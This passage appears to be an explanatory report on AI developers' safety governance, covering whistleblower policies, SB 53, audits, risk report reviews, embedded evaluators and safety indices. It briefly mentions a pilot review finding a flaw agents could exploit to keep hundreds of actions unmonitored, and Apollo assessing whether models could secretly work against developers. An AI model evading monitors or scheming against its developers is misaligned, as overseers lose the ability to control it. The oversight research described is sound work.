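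Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the employee may still discuss safety and reveal that the clause exists.

### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers harassment, fraud, biased outputs and privacy, among other concerns. Staff can report anonymously through an Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. The company treats misconduct concerns differently from AI safety concerns.

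| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, intentional violations of AI policies | Unsafe model behavior, weak safeguards, noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework |
| What reviewers ask | Did someone break a law or company policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Procedure | Investigators collect documents and interview people | The compliance team consults experts and may escalate to leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee |
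| Timing | Acknowledgment within two business days, normally an update within 30 days | No stated deadline |

OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. It has a reasonable argument, since many safety disputes are honest disagreements and an investigator looking for a culprit would handle them badly. But its policy treats a breach of the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern and an intentional violation of AI policies as misconduct. Whether a breach is formally investigated can therefore depend on whether it was deliberate, and OpenAI may need an investigation to establish that.

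The Tumbler Ridge case illustrates the weakness. Suppose the 2026 policy had applied in June 2025, and an employee who wanted to call the police had escalated the leaders' refusal. The compliance team would have asked whether the right leaders had made the decision with enough information. If they had, the team could have closed the matter without deciding whether the leaders should have called the police.

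AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly followed 8 of its 13 recommendations. But it found no way to appeal, and no assurance that OpenAI wouldn't claim attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report. Such a claim could make a retaliation lawsuit harder to win. AIWI advises employees with serious concerns to consult an independent lawyer first. It cites research showing that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most employees probably report to their employer first, so that figure doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator.

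### What California's law adds

SB 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties in January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

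Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly updates to officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer, the company must leave that officer out of the quarterly update. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy didn't commit to the monthly or quarterly updates, though the company may provide them in practice.

The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on the sales team who sees something alarming may not qualify. OpenAI doesn't restrict its anonymous channel this way, which AIWI called commendable. The law also covers a narrow range of concerns. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report suspected lawbreaking, but neither law gives much help to an employee who believes that a lawful chatbot is making lonely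 people dependent on it.

### Anthropic's procedural audit

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside organization to check whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. Under the policy, the audit covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the result.

This kind of procedural audit can catch a late report, a missing approval or a complaint that never reached the board. Those failures matter, and an outsider can check for them without expertise in biological weapons. But an auditor could have confirmed every step in the approval of the February 2026 Risk Report and still missed that contractors were using Claude without the bioweapon filters the report relied on.

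The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 won't ask whether a release was wise either.

### Outside review of Risk Reports

Anthropic's external reviewers assess the company's reasoning, say whether they disagree with its conclusions, and judge whether its redactions are reasonable. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Since April 2026, it has also been able to request a review itself.

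The timing makes the review less useful for stopping a release. Reviewers receive a report up to a week after the board and the LTBT do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the RSO have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board and the LTBT see a report, and may require this later.

For its review of the February report's section on automated research, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR criticized the support for Anthropic's conclusion, and the two sides then discussed changes. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. This is good evidence that a reviewer with extra access can make a company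 explain itself better, but not that a review can stop a release, since the report covered models that were already in use.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started giving this access to a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

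Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. METR still can't see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. If Anthropic's staff discuss a safety problem in a request for legal advice, METR may therefore never see that discussion.

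These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

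Anthropic gives newer partners less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies have provided access to and free use of their models. In contrast, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay its evaluation partner, the consulting firm Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the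 field over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose from an alarming report than METR does.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. That month, OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

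| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, with broad access to internal systems | No access to customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview |
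| METR at OpenAI | Look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks | One training run; a second, broader assessment still needs an agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

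Critics argued that OpenAI had promised much more than this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company decides much of what assessors can investigate and sets different terms for each. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI over copyright.) Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This omission is important because many of the most revealing records in the lawsuits against AI companies have been staff messages.

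OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

The interview rules are a more serious problem for employees who want to raise a concern. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't quietly warn the assessors about a problem that managers would prefer to hide. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data simply because it was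 unfavorable.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI was quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Outsiders can't tell whether the firings were justified, but other employees may well become less willing to talk to assessors.

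As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments under the agreements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That would be closer to examining the Safety Advisory Group's work, though Transluce would still be studying alignment tests rather than the group itself.

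### What assessors have found at OpenAI

The new assessments have not yet produced any known public reports, but two earlier exercises at OpenAI show what they might achieve. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11, 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this.

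OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The researchers had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and couldn't disclose those redactions on their own. METR used a better arrangement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to the report's conclusions. This lets readers know whether the missing parts matter without revealing any secrets.

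In the other exercise, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, Mother Jones reported. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Even with complete access, a small team may not be able to read enough to notice what a company has missed.

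### Grades and transparency scores

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaign group, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, and a panel of independent experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D-. Anthropic had the best grade in every area, including governance and accountability. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI much more powerful than today's.

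The experts used public documents and companies' answers to a survey. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside testers had examined early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidate for release. This answer is more informative than a statement that outsiders tested the model, but it comes from the company being graded.

Google DeepMind objected to the July 2025 edition, telling the Guardian that its safety work "extends well beyond what's captured". That may be true, since graders can't give credit for work they don't know about. FLI also campaigns for stricter limits on AI and organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so it isn't neutral. Its experts' individual judgments are more useful than the overall letter grades.

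The index can also miss failures. When Anthropic ranked first in December 2025, it was probably already running contractors' conversations without its bioweapon filters. Anthropic had published detailed descriptions of its safeguards, but the graders could not check whether those safeguards covered every user.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how many of 100 disclosure indicators they satisfy. The indicators cover subjects from training data to the effects of a company's models. In the December 2025 edition, the 13 companies averaged about 41 points, down from 58 in May 2024, though the researchers had changed the indicators. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

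IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose far more than most of its competitors do. It isn't evidence that IBM makes better decisions about which products to release, because a company could earn points by clearly describing a poor policy. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, argued in 2023 that the index distorts transparency by treating it as an end in itself and favoring the kind of documentation that commercial products have.

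### Whether companies keep their commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the White House from 2023 onward, using a detailed rubric and the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%.

The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 got zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence of security, so a company that had protected its weights could still get one. Companies have good reasons to keep details of their defenses private, which makes disclosure a poorer guide to what they actually do on this promise than on any of the others.

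Disclosure can also make a company seem to keep its promises better than it does. Anthropic publishes an account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, which lists measures such as bug bounties and an email address for reporting safety issues. A researcher can confirm that the address exists, but needs internal records to find out how quickly anyone responds or whether a report has ever changed a model.

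It can also be hard to decide which promise to check. In 2023, Anthropic committed to defining its fourth level of safety protections by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the full definition it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. It later added that its current policy defined the abilities that would require the fourth level, though Obsolete noted that the original promise also included specific warning tests.

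A researcher using the 2025 policy could correctly say that Anthropic had kept its word, while one using the 2023 policy could correctly say it had broken a promise. A fair study would record each promise when the company makes it and count later changes separately from breaches, so that a company couldn't improve its score by rewriting a promise shortly before it came due.
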